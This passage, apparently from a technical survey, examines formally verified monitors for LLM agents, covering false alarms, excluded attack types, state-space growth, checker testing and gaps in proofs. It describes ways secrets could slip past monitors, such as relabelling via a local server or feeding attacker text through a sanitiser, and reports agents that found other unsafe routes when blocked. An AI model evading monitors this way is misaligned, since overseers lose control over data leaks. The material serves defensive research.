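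Of Tether's 74 false alarms, 50 involved unrequested changes to protected files and seven involved undeclared addresses. An operator might want alerts about both. The other 17 came from commands that only opened sensitive files, such as a `grep` search of the whole disk. Tether detects that a command read a file but not whether any of the contents reached the model, so it treats them as if they did.

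The developers refined the policy on the benchmarks' own recordings, so both its detection rate and its false-alarm rate may be worse on new tasks. Even a false-alarm rate of 4.7% is a burden when attacks are rare. If one session in 1,000 contained an attack, Tether would raise about 47 false alarms for each attack.

The 344 attacks include only those whose actions Tether can model and the researchers could replay. The set excludes attacks that relied on background processes or database queries, although a stricter policy can block those channels entirely. It also excludes attacks that break no data-flow rule, such as inserting harmful code into a file the agent may edit. According to *Tether*, 28.2% of the recordings on one benchmark and 22.1% on the other required a judgement about content, which no formal monitor can provide.

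Blocking attacks also doesn't ensure that the agent finishes its work safely. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (Dantas, Nowroozi and colleagues, 2026), a review of 38 studies, describes an experiment in which a monitor blocked 94% of unsafe actions. In most settings, agents still completed fewer than 5% of tasks both safely and correctly, because they found other unsafe routes. This result comes from a single study, and the reviewers give it little weight until others repeat it.

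### State growth, and testing a checker by weakening the policy

*Responsibility Boundaries for Agentic Systems* (Lo, Alaoui Ismaili and Dessureault, 2026) checks a model of a monitor that tests eight conditions before each tool call. The model's configurations vary in which conditions hold, whether a person must approve, and whether the quotas for model calls and tool calls are each zero, one or two. The 2⁸ × 2 × 3 × 3 = 4,608 configurations have 203,712 reachable states in total.

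Each configuration has about 44 states on average, because the model allows at most two operations. The total grows mainly with the number of configurations, which doubles with each added condition. Twenty conditions would give about 19 million configurations.

Keeping each session's history takes even more computation. Shivakumar and colleagues' bounded search treats two histories as different even if they lead to the same situation. For a report-sending agent with six tools, it visited 66,575 nodes for sessions of up to six events and 12.3 million for up to eight. Searches limited to four or five events found no violation, but they also found no way to deliver the report. Agenra labels such a result "vacuous" because a search too short to reach any useful outcome offers little reassurance.

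*Gran*, by Bugliesi, Calzavara and colleagues, predates AI agents and checks access rules for Linux servers. The rules depend on which program is running, and a server can hold any number of programs, so the state space is unlimited. *Gran* makes it finite by grouping programs according to the policy entries that apply to them. The paper proves that the finite model has a leak exactly when the full system does, so it avoids the false alarms that a cruder grouping would cause.

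A checker may report no violations because it is faulty. To test theirs, Lo and colleagues weakened the monitor in ten ways, each time removing one of the eight conditions, the approval requirement or the quota. Their checker rejected all ten versions.

An operator can test policy (c) in the same way. If they remove the guard on `read_payroll`, the search should return `fetch_page`, `read_payroll`, `send_mail`. If they remove the guard on `fetch_page` instead, it should return `read_payroll`, `fetch_page`, `send_mail`. If someone had mistakenly listed `read_payroll` with no effects, the search would approve both weakened policies, and the operator would know that something was wrong.

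A weakened policy may pass because another rule prevents the same leak, so a pass isn't always a sign of error. The test also can't reveal a tool missing from the list, since no version of the policy would include it.

### What a proof about a model leaves unproved

Tether's proofs cover only what happens after the monitor has translated a command into actions. If the translation misses a way of copying a file, the copy doesn't get the file's label, and the theorem doesn't cover the resulting leak. The developers tested the translation by generating flows of data with known labels, carrying them out through randomly chosen shell commands and system calls, and comparing the results. Such tests can find mistakes but can't prove that none remain. The guarantee also depends on the operating system, the tracing software, the network proxy and Lean.

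The model can also omit behaviour that matters. Tether's published policy allows the agent to upload secret files to local addresses, and an upload doesn't change the receiving address's label. If a local server returned the file, the monitor would give the data the server's label, which might be Public. The rules would then let the secret into the language model's context, despite the first invariant. An operator could prevent this by labelling such servers Secret or by denying the upload.

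Agenra's monitor runs the same Lean functions that its proofs cover, which avoids a common gap between the code that is proved correct and the code that runs. The proofs do not cover the Python code that translates policies and calls the tools, and they assume that the monitor handles one call at a time. Lo and colleagues proved their results for a mathematical model and only tested the real compiler and runtime.

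A policy may also not match what the operator intended. In Agenra's example, a rule requires the text of an outgoing report to come from a function that removes private fields. The rule doesn't specify what goes into the function, so the agent could pass it an attacker's text and send the result, even though the monitor enforces the rule correctly.

This problem is more likely when language models write the formal rules. On one benchmark that Dantas and colleagues cite, only 24.8% to 34.2% of translations from ordinary language into a formal planning language had the right meaning. CaMeLoT narrows the task by having the model choose from ten kinds of rule, which ordinary code then turns into formulas. The model identified exactly the required actions for 85 of 97 user requests. For the other 12, a plan could pass the check without doing exactly what the user asked.

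Writing a precise model can itself expose faults in the real system. While describing the Linux access rules mathematically, Bugliesi and colleagues found that certain programs, which run with their owner's privileges, could bypass restrictions the policy was supposed to impose.
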